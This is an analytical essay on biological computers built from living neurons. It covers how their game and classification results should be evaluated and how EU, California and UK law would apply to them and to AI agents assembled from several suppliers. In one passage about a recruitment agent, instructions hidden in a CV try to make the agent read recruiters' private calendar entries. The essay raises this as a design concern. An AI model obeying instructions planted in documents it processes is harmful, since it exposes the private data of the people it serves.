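Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), at Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute Europe, ran a much better controlled experiment, reported in *Embodied Neurocomputation*. A simulated character searches a six-by-six grid for food by its smell. It can move forward, turn left or turn right. A sensor reports one of three values, depending on whether the smell is strongest to the left, straight ahead, or to the right or behind.

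The encoder turns this value into a pulse frequency. With a range of 4 to 40 pulses a second, for example, "left" becomes 4, "ahead" becomes 22 and "right or behind" becomes 40. In the later stage of the experiment, all the pulses arrived in the middle of the chip. The decoder counted spikes in three regions around that area, one for each action, and chose the action whose region had risen most above its usual level of activity.

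Unlike in Doom, neither the encoder nor the decoder could learn during a trial, so any improvement had to come from the cells. They had to respond to a frequency in the middle of the chip with activity in the correct region.

Zhou and colleagues tried 1,296 combinations of pulse settings, tested a shortlist of 64 in more depth, and ended with 12 that consistently beat the controls. In all, they used 26 cultures and about 4,000 hours of play. Under the best 1% of settings in one part of the experiment, the neurons' actions were correct 39% of the time in the first episode and 53% in the fifth, compared with 33% expected by chance.

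Two further controls support the view that the cells were responsible. When the researchers played the game on chips with nutrient fluid but no neurons, the match stayed at about 10%. When they shuffled which region stood for which action in recordings of the best trials, the improvement mostly disappeared.

The shuffled recordings also showed how little the neurons had learned. Swapping only left and right kept about two-thirds of the improvement, because most of it was moving forward at the right time. The match rose from 39% to 53%, but it was still 39% in the fourth episode, and nearly all of the rise came in the last. Among the best 10% of settings, the rise was smaller, from 35% to 42%.

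A live version of the shuffling would be more convincing. The researchers could swap two regions while a culture is playing and see whether it learns the new arrangement. A culture whose wiring happened to suit the first arrangement would fail, while one that learned from feedback should recover.

### Picking 12 settings out of 1,296

Anyone who tries 1,296 settings and keeps the best will find some that succeeded by luck. Even if no setting had any effect, about 13 would score in the top 1% of what random play produces. To guard against this, Zhou and colleagues looked for high scores in two differently prepared groups of cultures in the first stage, and repeated each setting four times in the second. They also report that the learning reappeared in different cultures and sessions.

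The 12 winning settings are also close together, covering every combination of three maximum frequencies, two pulse lengths and two speeds of play, with the other settings the same. Twelve lucky results would probably be more scattered, unless the researchers chose the best values of each setting separately, which would always produce a complete set of combinations. To measure the size of the effect fairly, another laboratory could run just these 12 settings on new cultures and report every result.

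### What "equal interactions" leaves out

Zhou and colleagues also compared the neurons with a Deep Q-Network (DQN), a standard reinforcement learning program that estimates how much reward each action will bring. They gave each 150 moves. The neurons scored 1.18 times as high as the DQN when they played without a break and 1.25 times as high when they played five episodes with rests. The researchers had tuned the DQN by trying about 9,500 settings.

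In the comparison, the neurons needed less experience than the DQN, which took at least four times as many episodes to reach the same score. But a computer can play those extra episodes almost instantly, while a culture needs roughly 15 to 30 minutes for 150 moves, including the feedback. With up to 200 times the original number of episodes, the DQN reached about 75% of the maximum score.

The rules also let the DQN use each experience only once, whereas a DQN normally has the advantage of storing its experiences and learning from them repeatedly. This restriction matched the neurons' situation, but someone choosing a machine for a real task would have no reason to accept it. The neurons may have benefited from earlier practice, since the cultures rested for only two minutes between trials. Zhou and colleagues concede that effects from one trial could have carried over to the next.

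A much simpler program might have beaten both the neurons and the DQN. The task has three sensor values and three actions, so a learner could keep a table of nine numbers and update it after each move. Zhou and colleagues left out such methods because they wanted to compare two complex learners. That is reasonable for studying how neurons learn, but without a comparison to simpler methods, beating the DQN on this task is weak evidence that neurons are useful.

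The number of moves does not measure energy either. The median CL1 used 22.7 watts, and Zhou and colleagues mention that a workstation with a graphics processor may use around 600 watts. But a DQN with eight hidden units would run on a far smaller computer. Zhou and colleagues accept that nobody can yet compare energy use fairly.

### Digits, Braille and 15 linked computers

In *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks*, Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues (2026) at the Dresden University of Technology studied a different task, distinguishing handwritten zeros from ones. They used a CL1 in Melbourne over the internet. They shrank each image to 16 pixels and assigned one electrode to each pixel. They trained a decoder on the neurons' responses to known digits, then froze the decoder and gave the neurons feedback on each answer.

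The best session reached 95.6% accuracy, but the system had already scored 91.9% before the neurons received any feedback. What the neurons learned could therefore account for at most 3.7 percentage points. The rest came from a trained decoder reading responses that already differed between the two digits. A simple program that read the 16 pixels directly would probably have done at least as well, since a zero has a hole in the middle and a one does not.

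All the results came from one culture, and Schottlender and colleagues reported the best session for each method. The winning method had 55 sessions and the others had between one and seven, so it had many more chances at an unusually good session. With four classes instead of two, accuracy fell to 50.6%, compared with 25% for guessing.

Organoids have produced a comparable result. McRae (2026), in *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs*, reports that human forebrain organoids about a millimetre wide processed signals from Braille characters with up to 83% accuracy when researchers combined several organoids. "Read" in the headline means that software could use the organoids' responses to distinguish the characters, not that the organoids understood any text.

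Combining cultures also helps. In October 2026, Cortical Labs presented HIVE, a system of 15 linked CL1s. WATTBA's *Vijftien computers met menselijke hersencellen werken samen en presteren beter dan één* (2026) gives these scores for guiding a character across a grid, as shares of the maximum:

- a DQN: about 32%
- the best single CL1: 40%
- several CL1s deciding each move together: about 70%
- groups of CL1s that each handled part of the task: about 80%

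In a separate symbol-recognition test, linking seven units raised accuracy from about 80% to 99%, according to the company's own preliminary figures.

Much of that improvement may come from voting. If seven units choose between two answers, and each is right 80% of the time and makes its mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 97% of the time, even if no unit learns anything from the others. If ordinary software collects the votes, part of the credit for the improvement belongs to that software.

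Edwards (2026), in *Makers of world's first biological computer combine 15 living computers*, reports the company's claim that the groups of neurons began to specialise without being taught to. But the 80% score came from a test in which the researchers had divided the work between groups. To separate the effect of any spontaneous specialisation from that of the assigned division, they could compare HIVE with the same cultures playing separately and a program that counts their votes.

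The DQN is also a weak baseline here. The ratio of 40 to 32 is 1.25, the same as in the Honda experiment, so this may be the same DQN after only 150 moves. With far more practice, the Honda DQN reached 75%, close to HIVE's best score.

### What an evaluator would have to remove

To credit a capability to the neurons, an evaluator needs several ablations, because each rules out a different explanation.

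| Change to the system | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Replace the spikes with noise or zeros | Whether the actions depend on the signal from the chip |
| Replace the cells with a simulated relay that always responds in the same way | Whether the cells do more than pass the signal on |
| Freeze the encoder and decoder | Whether the cells can improve without help from learning software |
| Keep the cells but give feedback unrelated to performance | Whether the cells learn from the feedback |
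| Remove the cells and let the software choose actions directly | Whether the cells make the whole machine better or worse |

Cole published the first of these and mentioned part of the third. Zhou and colleagues did the third thoroughly, and the Pong study included a version of the fourth by leaving out feedback. None included all five. The relay is the most important one missing from the Doom demonstration, where the encoder was free to learn.

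Even a full set of ablations may not yield a single figure for what the neurons contribute. Suppose a game has a maximum score of 100 and an evaluator gets these invented results:

| | Simulated relay | Living cells |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder frozen | 10 | 20 |
| Encoder learning | 50 | 52 |

The cells add 10 points when the encoder is frozen but only 2 when it can learn, because a good encoder can earn most of the points without them. Both figures are correct. A company advertising its neurons would prefer the first, but a buyer who will run the machine with a learning encoder needs the second.

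An evaluator who only wants to know whether the machine is dangerous can test it as a whole, without working out which part learns. So far there is little danger to find. The most carefully tested cultures chose the correct move out of three about half the time, after researchers had searched through more than a thousand settings to reach that level.

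## Which laws apply to computers made with living neurons

A biological computer that plays Doom poorly can still fall under AI law. Paragraph 13 of the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the AI Act counts biological or organic systems as "machine-based", alongside quantum computers, "so long as they provide computational capacity". The guidelines do not bind the courts, so a judge could disregard this interpretation.

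Paragraph 12 adds that an AI system must be "computationally driven and based on machine operations". The CL1's chip, electronics and software clearly meet this condition, so the whole device would be machine-based even if the Commission had not mentioned biology. Paragraph 13 matters for the narrower question of whether the neurons are part of the system or something it acts on, like the chemicals in a laboratory robot.

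The Commission does not explain how to show that cells provide computational capacity. A culture that only passes pulses from the encoder to the decoder, as a cable would, does almost no computation. If the Commission means that the cells must do useful work in the task at hand, the same culture could be part of the system when running one program but not another. The Commission more likely means that the cells must be of a kind that can compute, since it accepts quantum computers without requiring that a particular one be useful.

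### The seven elements applied to a CL1

The Act's definition of an AI system has seven elements, and a CL1 that plays a game meets most of them easily.

| Element | How the CL1 meets it | Any doubt? |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | It has a chip, electronics and software | Only about the cells |
| Autonomy | Nobody chooses the individual moves | No |
| Adaptiveness | Optional, but the cells can change with experience | No |
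| Objectives | The program rewards good moves | Yes, if no program is running |
| Inference | The software or the cells learn which moves work | Yes, if only the cells learn |
| Outputs | It chooses an action | No |
| Influence on an environment | It moves a game character, and McRae reports that lab-grown neurons have guided robot dogs | No |

Inference is the hardest requirement. The Commission interprets it to mean that developers must have built the system with an AI technique, either machine learning or reasoning from encoded knowledge. Cole trained his Doom encoder by reinforcement learning, so his system would qualify even without the neurons. In the food-searching game, Zhou and colleagues fixed the rules of the encoder and decoder, so only the cells could learn. If the cells are outside the system, the rest looks like the rule-following software that the Commission excludes.

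If the cells are inside the system, a court would have to decide whether their learning is machine learning. The European Commission describes reinforcement learning as trial and error guided by feedback, which fits the cells well, although the Commission surely had software in mind. A regulator could also argue that Zhou and colleagues' use of data to choose among 1,296 settings was a form of machine learning. But the more of the learning the neurons do instead of the software, the more the Act's application depends on half a sentence in non-binding guidelines.

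The system would probably not be excluded if a company also argued that a basic statistical rule would match the neurons on a small grid. The Commission's examples of such rules are much cruder, such as predicting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

The Commission expects the Act to impose no duties for the vast majority of AI systems. Nora Santalu, a lawyer writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. A CL1 that a university uses to study epilepsy is therefore exempt. If a bank used the same machine to score borrowers, the machine would be a high-risk system, provided it counted as an AI system.

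### Who the provider would be

Most of the duties for a high-risk system fall on its provider, whose name it carries. The Act also sets separate duties for deployers, importers, distributors, product manufacturers and authorised representatives (Covington, *EU AI Act Key Considerations for the Life Sciences Sector*, 2025). Spichak (2026), in *Biocomputing*, describes three ways to use a CL1, which lead to different answers about who has which duties.

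| How the customer uses the CL1 | Who grows the cells | Who writes the program | Likely provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the machine | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Rents it through the cloud | Cortical Labs | Customer | Probably the customer |
| Has Cortical Labs run everything | Cortical Labs | Cortical Labs | Whichever company puts its name on the result |

The customer is the likely provider in the second row because a CL1 without a program has no task. Cortical Labs could compare itself to a company that rents out graphics processors, but it also supplies an operating system that, according to Lab Online's *Biological computer could revolutionise medical sciences*, sends information to the neurons and converts their activity into actions. If a customer relies on this software for most of the work, Cortical Labs looks more like a joint developer. Its website also weakens the comparison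 by advertising "Artificial Actual Intelligence".

The cells can also be on another continent. IT Brief Australia reports that the company has opened its cloud to users worldwide and has a partner for a biological data centre in Singapore. The Act would still apply to a European bank using the system, because it covers deployers in the EU wherever the provider is based.

The developer of a language model can test one set of weights and give every customer an exact copy, but nobody can copy a culture of living neurons. The cells last six months at most, so a bank that used a CL1 for five years would need at least ten cultures, each with slightly different wiring. If the provider planned for these replacements in its original assessment, they might not count as substantial modifications, but it would still need evidence that tests on one culture predict how the next will behave.

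In *An Analysis of the Governance, Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications of Biocomputing*, Sirbu and Floridi (2026) argue that biological computers need their own rules, partly for this kind of reason. Inspectors cannot check such a machine step by step, so they may have to accept a statistical estimate of its accuracy and monitor it while it runs. Most of the paper is about DNA and bacteria, but the proposal also suits neurons. The bank's provider could report the range of error rates across many cultures and test each new culture before it scores borrowers.

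### "Engineered or machine-based" in California

California's law on the most advanced AI models, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), appears to cover living cells more clearly. It defines an "artificial intelligence model" as an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers how to produce outputs from its inputs. Making the neurons for a CL1 is engineering in any ordinary sense, and the word "or" suggests that a system can qualify without being machine-based.

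The lawmakers probably did not have neurons in mind. The US standards agency, NIST, had already used the phrase in its guidance on AI risk, adapting it from OECD and international standards texts. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shows that a bill the governor vetoed in 2024 also contained it. Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* suggests that "engineered" may be broader than "machine-based", but the problem it raises is that "machine-based" leaves out the people who work as part of a system.

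The breadth of the definition makes no practical difference, because the law's duties apply only to developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Neurons perform neither kind of operation, so training them in a dish would never count toward this threshold. The law also treats some thefts of model weights as safety incidents, but a connection between two living cells is not a weight under the law, which defines a weight as a numerical parameter.

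A biological computer could become powerful without crossing this threshold, and no official could then extend the law to it. According to the committee's *SB 53* (2025), lawmakers removed the Attorney General's proposed power to adjust which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's technology department will recommend changes every year from 2027, and the Legislature will decide. This is adequate for now, since today's cultures are nowhere near capable of causing the catastrophic harms the law addresses.

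### Laws on human tissue

AI law is about what the machine does to other people. UK tissue law sets very few limits on what people may do with the cells, although it is the more obvious place to look for them.

Jackson (2024), in *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research*, explains that the Human Tissue Act 2004 mainly protects donors. Researchers generally need a person's consent to take their tissue. But the Act does not cover cell lines or other cells that have divided in culture, because those cells formed outside the body. A scientist who orders a banked line and grows a brain organoid from it does not need approval from an ethics committee. Jackson discusses organoids, but the same exclusion should apply to the flat cultures in a CL1, because their cells have also divided in the laboratory.

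British law is much stricter about embryos and animals than about organoids. Researchers need a licence to work on a human embryo, and it is a crime to keep one growing for more than 14 days. For experiments on mice, the government must separately approve the laboratory, the researcher and the project. No British authority has similar responsibility for organoids. The International Society for Stem Cell Research exempted them from specialised review in its 2021 guidelines because it saw no biological evidence of consciousness or pain.

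Jackson proposes a limit on how far brain organoids may develop, perhaps based on their age or electrical activity, and a specialist committee to monitor the field. The philosopher Jonathan Birch would give that job to the committee that already advises on animal research. Jackson sees some merit in this but points out that nobody has the expertise to recognise distress in an organoid as vets can in a mouse. Animal researchers must also replace sentient animals where they can, and organoids are one of the replacements. If researchers had to replace sentient organoids too, the rule would become circular.

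The United States has a similar gap. It regulates stem cell research and animal experiments, but not the particular problems that organoids raise. In Undark's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions* (2026), Stanford law professor Hank Greely says that twenty connected organoids could be about the size of a mouse brain, and that mice almost certainly feel pain. Scientists are allowed to cause mice pain under regulation, he says, but with organoids "there's nobody to regulate them".

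In November 2025, Greely and the neuroscientist Sergiu Pașca gathered experts at Asilomar in California to discuss what kind of body might oversee the field, and who would run and fund it. A week earlier, in the journal *Science*, Pașca and others had called for at least a global system to monitor the field. Greely told Undark that most people at the meeting seemed to want something to watch over organoid research, but they reached no obvious consensus on what it should be or what watching over the research would mean.

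### Does a dish contain a nervous system?

Stanford Law School's *Are Neural Organoids Part of “Neurotechnology”?* concludes that the UNESCO and OECD recommendations on neurotechnology probably do not cover organoids, though a regulator would have some room to argue otherwise. The OECD has had its recommendation since 2019, and UNESCO adopted its own in the same month as the Asilomar meeting. UNESCO defines neurotechnology as devices, systems and procedures that "directly measure, access, monitor, analyse, predict or modulate the nervous system", and the OECD's definition is very similar. Neither text mentions organoids.

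A CL1 fits UNESCO's wording better than an organoid alone does, because it is a device with hardware and software that both measures and stimulates neurons. The remaining doubt is whether its neurons count as a nervous system. In ordinary usage, a nervous system is part of an animal and connects its brain to its senses and muscles, which a layer of cells on a chip does not do.

Stanford Law School recommends that officials state that the OECD and UNESCO rules do not apply to organoids for now, because the drafters were thinking of medical and consumer devices. That seems right, since rules for devices that people wear or have implanted would be a poor guide to what a company may do with cells in a dish, and UNESCO's recommendation is not legally binding anyway. The OECD and UNESCO could still apply their rules to organoids later if nobody writes better ones.

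### What the donors agreed to

The neurons in a CL1 are grown from volunteers' blood, according to All About Industries' *Computers now run with real brain cells*. Many researchers use cells from donors who gave broad consent, agreeing to future research without knowing what it would be. This lets a cell bank supply the same cell line to many laboratories without contacting the donor each time. But someone who gave blood to help cure a disease may not have imagined that a company would rent out neurons grown from it. In *Brains in a Dish*, Marshall (2025) warns that donors may unwittingly allow a small, partial copy of their brain to do computing work.

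Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University, points out in The Scientist's *As Neural Organoid Research Accelerates, Scientists Discuss Ethics* that the longer cultures live, the harder it is to tell donors what will happen to their cells. She mentions cultures that last 1,000 days and academic projects that become commercial. *We Are Admittedly Creeped Out by These Chunks of Human Brain Matter* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that scientists have since kept human brain organoids for five years to study how they age. Banked cell lines can outlast any one culture, and donors cannot be fully anonymous because the cells carry their DNA.

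Existing safeguards depend on where the cells come from:

- The University of California, Irvine, accepts lines from recognised registries. For other material, it requires that donors gave voluntary, informed consent and received no valuable compensation, according to UCI's *Acceptably Derived Checklist* (2026).
- EBiSC, a European bank, distributes stem cell lines for research use. It is unclear whether renting out computing time would count as research.
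- Buyers of a CL1 need ethical approval to create new cell lines, according to TechRadar's *What a deal! You can now rent human brain cells*. Cloud users do not create any, so they may never have to think about the donor.

Ethics committees can also permit uses that donors did not explicitly agree to. ECACC's *Culture Collections’ ethical considerations for obtaining cell lines* describes a case in which people gave samples for genetic research into motor neurone disease, and in 2014 a committee allowed scientists to use the stored cells in other studies. Most of those donors might well have agreed if asked.

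Greely argues that controversial uses require more than blanket consent, although he does not see large numbers of donors complaining. Contacting past donors would be expensive, and Jackson notes that some would prefer to be left alone. Asking new donors a separate question about commercial computing would be much easier. *Brain organoids and organoid intelligence* (Hartung, Morales Pantoja and Smirnova, 2024) discusses the more ambitious idea of giving donors some long-term control over the use of their cells. This would respect donors more, but a cell bank would have to stay in touch with them for decades.

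### When the neurons are the user's own

In a brain–computer interface, the neurons in the signal path are the user's own. A headset or implant records the user's brain activity, and a decoder turns it into an action, such as moving a robotic arm. Some devices also stimulate the brain. The loop resembles a CL1's, except that the living part is a person.

The Commission cannot have meant paragraph 13 to make the user's brain part of the AI system, although a literal reading would do so because the brain provides computational capacity. The Act describes autonomy as independence from human involvement, so a person who controls the machine must be outside it. The provider also does not supply the user's brain, whereas a company that rents out a CL1 supplies the neurons along with the chip.

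The decoder is the part that the Act most clearly covers. In her article for the IAPP, Santalu gives the example of a headset that measures electrical activity in the brain. Even if the headset contains no AI, a decoder that runs in a phone app or in the cloud still counts as an AI system. The provider could then be the app's developer instead of the company that made the headset.

Medical device law also applies if the product has a medical purpose. It treats the implant or headset and its software as the device, and the user as the patient. In the United States, the exemption for software that a doctor can review would not cover the decoder, because it excludes programs that analyse signals from equipment that measures the body.

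Both sets of rules leave the brain outside the product, but nobody can measure how well the product works without one. Suppose a decoder interprets 60% of a new user's commands correctly and 90% after a month. The software may have adapted to the user, or the user may have learned to produce clearer signals. Freezing the decoder would help to show which, as it did for neurons in a dish. If only the user improved, an advertised accuracy of 90% would apply to experienced users, but the next patient to steer a wheelchair with the decoder would start at 60%. Device regulators can address this by requiring trials with patients, including beginners.

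The AI Act's bans depend on what a decoder is used for. An employer may not use a decoder to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Santalu notes that the Commission treats attention as an emotion or intention but fatigue as a physical state, although a tired worker also pays less attention. Two companies could therefore be recording nearly the same signal under different rules if one measures drowsiness and the other measures concentration.

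The Commission also warns that a game could use a brain interface to extract a player's bank details. Santalu doubts that the ban on manipulative AI would cover this. The study the Commission probably had in mind involved hackers who learned which brain signals went with which keystrokes and then watched someone type a password. Stealing a password this way does not distort the victim's behaviour.

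### AI rules, bioethics or the law as it stands

There is a good argument for applying AI rules to biological computers. Wrongly refusing someone a loan does the same harm when neurons produced the score, and a bank should not be able to escape its duties by changing its processor. But AI rules don't cover donors' wishes or the welfare of the cells, and they require almost nothing for the research that people currently do with a CL1.

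Others think bioethics should take the lead. Thomas Hartung, who works on biological computers at Johns Hopkins University, has an ethicist attend all his laboratory's meetings, and Spichak reports that Cortical Labs and its Swiss competitor FinalSpark also work with bioethicists. Involving ethicists brings up problems while an experiment is still easy to change. But it is voluntary, and an ethicist who specialises in tissue would not necessarily check whether a machine discriminates between borrowers.

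The case for leaving the law alone rests on how simple the cultures are. Hartung himself says the experiments are still very far from producing anything ethically relevant. Jackson quotes researchers who consider worries about conscious organoids highly speculative, because even primitive consciousness would need a much more complex structure. Restrictions would also hinder medical research. Scientists used brain organoids to show how the Zika virus damages developing brains and, within two years, to find a drug that could protect babies in the womb.

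Alysson Muotri, at the University of California, San Diego, is among the few scientists who disagree. He believes that organoids may already be conscious in "their own way", Undark reports. Others worry that researchers will learn to build complex organoids before they learn to detect suffering in them. A developmental limit like the one Jackson proposes would guard against this without stopping current work.

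These positions conflict less once concern for the tissue is separated from concern about what the machine can do.

| | Simple culture | Complex organoid |
|---|---|---|
| Used to test drugs in a laboratory | Little concern of either kind | Concern for the tissue |
| Used to decide on loans | Concern about the machine | Both |

Tissue rules should depend on how far the cells have developed, because a better AI model does not make the cells more likely to suffer. AI rules should depend on what the machine is used for, because a more complex organoid does no harm to borrowers if it never scores them. Donor consent is a problem even in the top left corner of the table, because commercial machines already contain people's cells.

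The Commission could fix the definition of an AI system by adding one sentence, saying that whatever a provider supplies between the input and the output is part of the system, whether or not it is alive. A regulator would then not have to prove that the neurons compute, and a user's own brain would not count as part of the system.

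## AI agents with several suppliers, and models still in testing, under the EU AI Act

A rule that counts everything a provider supplies as part of the system is easy to apply when one company builds the whole system. But AI agents usually combine the work of several companies. One develops the language model, another writes the scaffold (the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts), and others run the databases and calendars the agent uses. If the agent unfairly rejects a job applicant, any of these companies' products could have caused it.

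### Two regulated objects in one agent

The AI Act does not define "agent". Nannini and colleagues regard this as deliberate, because lawmakers wanted a definition of AI systems that would not need revising whenever designs changed. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* also treats the existing definitions as sufficient. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and, because it has some kind of interface, is also an AI system.

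The Commission wrote "typically" because people use the word "agent" for different things. Its digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, had earlier prompted questions about whether agents always qualify as AI systems, according to MLex's *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*. The doubt matters little for agents that companies sell, because a program that plans its own steps, calls tools and sends emails meets every element of the Act's definition of an AI system.

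When an agent is built on another company's model, regulators therefore have both the model and the agent to examine. The model's developer must document the model, follow copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP of training compute, its developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The agent's provider has separate duties, which for a high-risk agent include managing its risks, testing its accuracy, logging what it does and designing it so that people can oversee it.

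AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* points out that the model developer's work does not fulfil the agent provider's duties. When testing a model, the developer cannot know which databases customers will later connect to it.

### A recruitment agent, part by part

Suppose a retailer wants to hire shop assistants and buys an agent from a software vendor. The agent works in four steps:

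1. It reads the job description and fetches applications from a database.
2. It scores each applicant and ranks them.
3. After a recruiter approves the shortlist, it books interviews through a calendar tool.
4. It drafts rejection emails to everyone else.

| Participant | Contribution | Position under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The language model | Provider of the general-purpose model |
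| Vendor | The scaffold, the prompts and the finished agent, sold under its own name | Provider of the high-risk system |
| Database company | Storage and search of applications | Supplier to the vendor |
| Calendar company | Interview bookings | Supplier to the vendor |
| Retailer | Use of the agent for hiring | Deployer |

The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, and the European Commission interprets this broadly in its May 2026 draft guidelines. Software that scores or ranks applicants is high-risk if it appreciably influences the decision, even if a recruiter makes the final choice. Software that only converts CVs to another format, or sorts degrees into standard categories, can be exempt because the task is preparatory.

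The vendor could not avoid the rules by dividing its agent into a converter, a scorer and a scheduler, because the Commission's draft expressly applies its rule against splitting up products to agents that coordinate through linked actions. A component stays outside the rules only if it is genuinely separable and feeds nothing that materially influences an individual case. A calendar that books whoever the recruiter has approved probably stays outside. But if the calendar offered slots in order of score and dropped candidates who didn't get a slot, it would help decide who got an interview.

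The vendor is responsible for showing that the whole agent meets the Act's requirements, including what it does with its tools. Under Article 25(4), companies that supply tools, services or components for a high-risk system must agree in writing with its provider on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. The database company must therefore make such an agreement with the vendor.

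This arrangement makes sense because some faults appear only in the assembled agent. Suppose the database's search function skips CVs saved in an unusual file format. The model might correctly rank every applicant it receives, so a test with CVs pasted directly into the prompt would find no fault. A test would have to start with the database to show that some applicants never reached the model.

The vendor also has to decide what the agent may do with each tool. Nannini and colleagues argue that the vendor should enforce these limits in the tool's interface, because a model may not follow an instruction in its prompt. If the calendar connection lets the agent create appointments but not read recruiters' private entries, instructions written into a CV cannot make the agent read them.

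The model developer's position is less clear. Article 25(2) requires the original provider of a system to help a company that turns it into a high-risk one, unless the provider has clearly specified that nobody may change the system in that way. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, notes that the duty to help under Article 25(4) has no such exception. A company that forbids high-risk uses might therefore still have to help when a customer builds the company's product into a recruitment agent.

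### When the retailer becomes the provider

According to the general part of the European Commission's draft, the retailer can take on a provider's duties in three ways: by putting its own name on a high-risk system, by substantially modifying one, or by changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. In the first case, a contract may allocate the duties differently.

The third way would apply if the retailer licensed a general chat assistant and wrote software that sent it CVs and returned a ranked shortlist. The retailer would become the provider of a recruitment system because it had given the assistant a high-risk purpose, even though the assistant itself was unchanged.

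Schnurr describes a harder case, in which a company gives the same assistant to all its employees. Some people in human resources use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills, but still rank the candidates themselves. If this use were enough to create a high-risk system, a great many employers would become providers without intending to. But an employer could avoid the rules if such use never counted, by letting its staff improvise what a vendor would have had to build, document and test.

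The Commission's draft puts some of this burden on whoever sells the assistant. If the seller presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the assistant screening applicants. This gives sellers a reason to match their marketing to their restrictions, but a small software company with a general product must either exclude high-risk uses convincingly or prepare for the strictest rules.

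An agent can also end up in a high-risk use without anybody choosing it. A manager might ask an office agent to "deal with the applications in my inbox", and the agent might rank them. Article 25 assumes that somebody modifies a system's purpose, but here the seller may have excluded recruitment and the manager may not have known that the agent would rank anyone. Schnurr asks the Commission for guidance on this case. The most practical answer would be for the seller to block the task in the software, since only the seller can prevent the ranking in advance for every customer.

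### What counts as a substantial modification

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. If the system is later substantially modified, it counts as new and needs another assessment. Article 3(23) limits substantial modifications to unplanned changes that affect compliance or alter the intended purpose.

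Schnurr works through several changes to a recruitment system that its vendor assessed for entry-level retail jobs.

| Change | Who makes it | Is it substantial? |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing existing staff for promotion, with new personnel data and video analysis | Retailer | Probably, if the assessment did not cover it |
| Using the system for every job the retailer advertises | Retailer | Unclear |
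| Retraining on the last 12 months of applications | Retailer | Unclear, because results may shift between groups |
| Changing the score weights and the cut-off through the vendor's settings | Retailer | Unclear, although no code changes |
| Replacing the language model with a newer one | Vendor | Depends on what the assessment anticipated |

How much work falls to whoever changes an AI system often depends on how broadly the vendor wrote the original assessment. A broad assessment costs more at the start than a narrow one, but it leaves room for later changes and so passes on less of the work.

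A vendor could abuse this by writing that it "may replace the model with later versions" and treating every replacement as foreseen. That would defeat the purpose of the rule, because nobody can assess a model that does not yet exist. For systems that keep learning after sale, Article 43(4) exempts only changes that the provider determined in advance and documented. The same standard would work well for replacement models if the vendor specified tests they must pass, such as a maximum error rate and a maximum gap between men's and women's scores, and treated a switch to a model that fails them as a substantial modification.

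Small changes can also add up. Suppose an update counts as routine if it raises the error rate by no more than two percentage points. Six updates that each add one point would all pass, but the error rate would end up six points higher than when the vendor assessed the system. Schnurr suggests that the Commission consider a periodic check of the total change. He also warns against defining substantial modification so broadly that companies stop improving their products for fear of new paperwork. His paper belongs to a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in a narrow definition. The concern is still legitimate, because an employer would be worse off if its vendor were afraid to replace a biased model.

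When a system has several suppliers, it can change even though its provider has done nothing. In Schnurr's hospital example, one program estimates patients' surgical risk, and a second uses the estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its program on newer patients, which makes it more accurate. The estimates now have a different meaning, so the second program may miss patients who are getting worse. Neither vendor has substantially modified its own product, but the combination is more dangerous.

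The recruitment agent has the same weakness, because it will receive different applications if the database company changes how its search ranks results. The Act does not appear to directly require a company that modifies another's system to tell the original provider, and Schnurr finds little in it on how companies should notify each other of changes. The vendor can use its written agreements to require notice before each update, and can then rerun the whole agent on a fixed set of applications.

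### One-third of the original compute

The Commission uses a numerical test for companies that modify a general-purpose model itself. Under its July 2025 guidelines, such a company can become the provider of the modified model if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of this, Nannini and colleagues report, the company must have used more than one-third of the compute that went into the original:

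C(change) > C(original) / 3

Suppose a developer used 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model with 100 billion parameters. The limit for anyone who modifies it is 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The recruitment vendor trains the model further on 100,000 old applications of about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) each, or 200 million tokens. A common estimate is six operations per parameter per token, which gives 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. The vendor would have to repeat this training 25,000 times to reach the limit.

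Nearly all companies that adapt models will therefore remain outside the rules for model providers. This is convenient for them, and it leaves duties such as summarising the training data with the developer who chose most of that data. But compute is a poor measure of what a change does. Nannini and colleagues note that critics consider the test both too broad and too narrow. A long training run on routine documents might barely change a model's behaviour, while a short one could remove its safeguards. The guidelines are not binding, so a court could use another criterion.

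The vendor is still the provider of the recruitment agent, whatever the result of the compute test. If the vendor's short training run makes the scores less fair to women, the vendor must deal with that under the rules for high-risk systems. The gap is more serious for products that are not high-risk, because nobody has to assess the altered model under those rules.

### The AlienChat conviction

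Changing a prompt uses no training compute, but it can affect who is held responsible for a model's output. In September 2025, a Shanghai court convicted the developers of the AlienChat app of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because the components around the model had elicited the content. This was a first-instance judgment, so it may not be final.

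The court's distinction would be easy to test by sending the same 100 requests to the model with and without the app's prompts, using the version of the model that the app used at the time. Suppose, as an invented example, that the model produced obscene replies to 5 requests on its own and to 80 with the prompts. The app developers' prompts would then clearly have caused most of the obscene replies. If the figures were 70 and 80, the model's maker would have more to explain.

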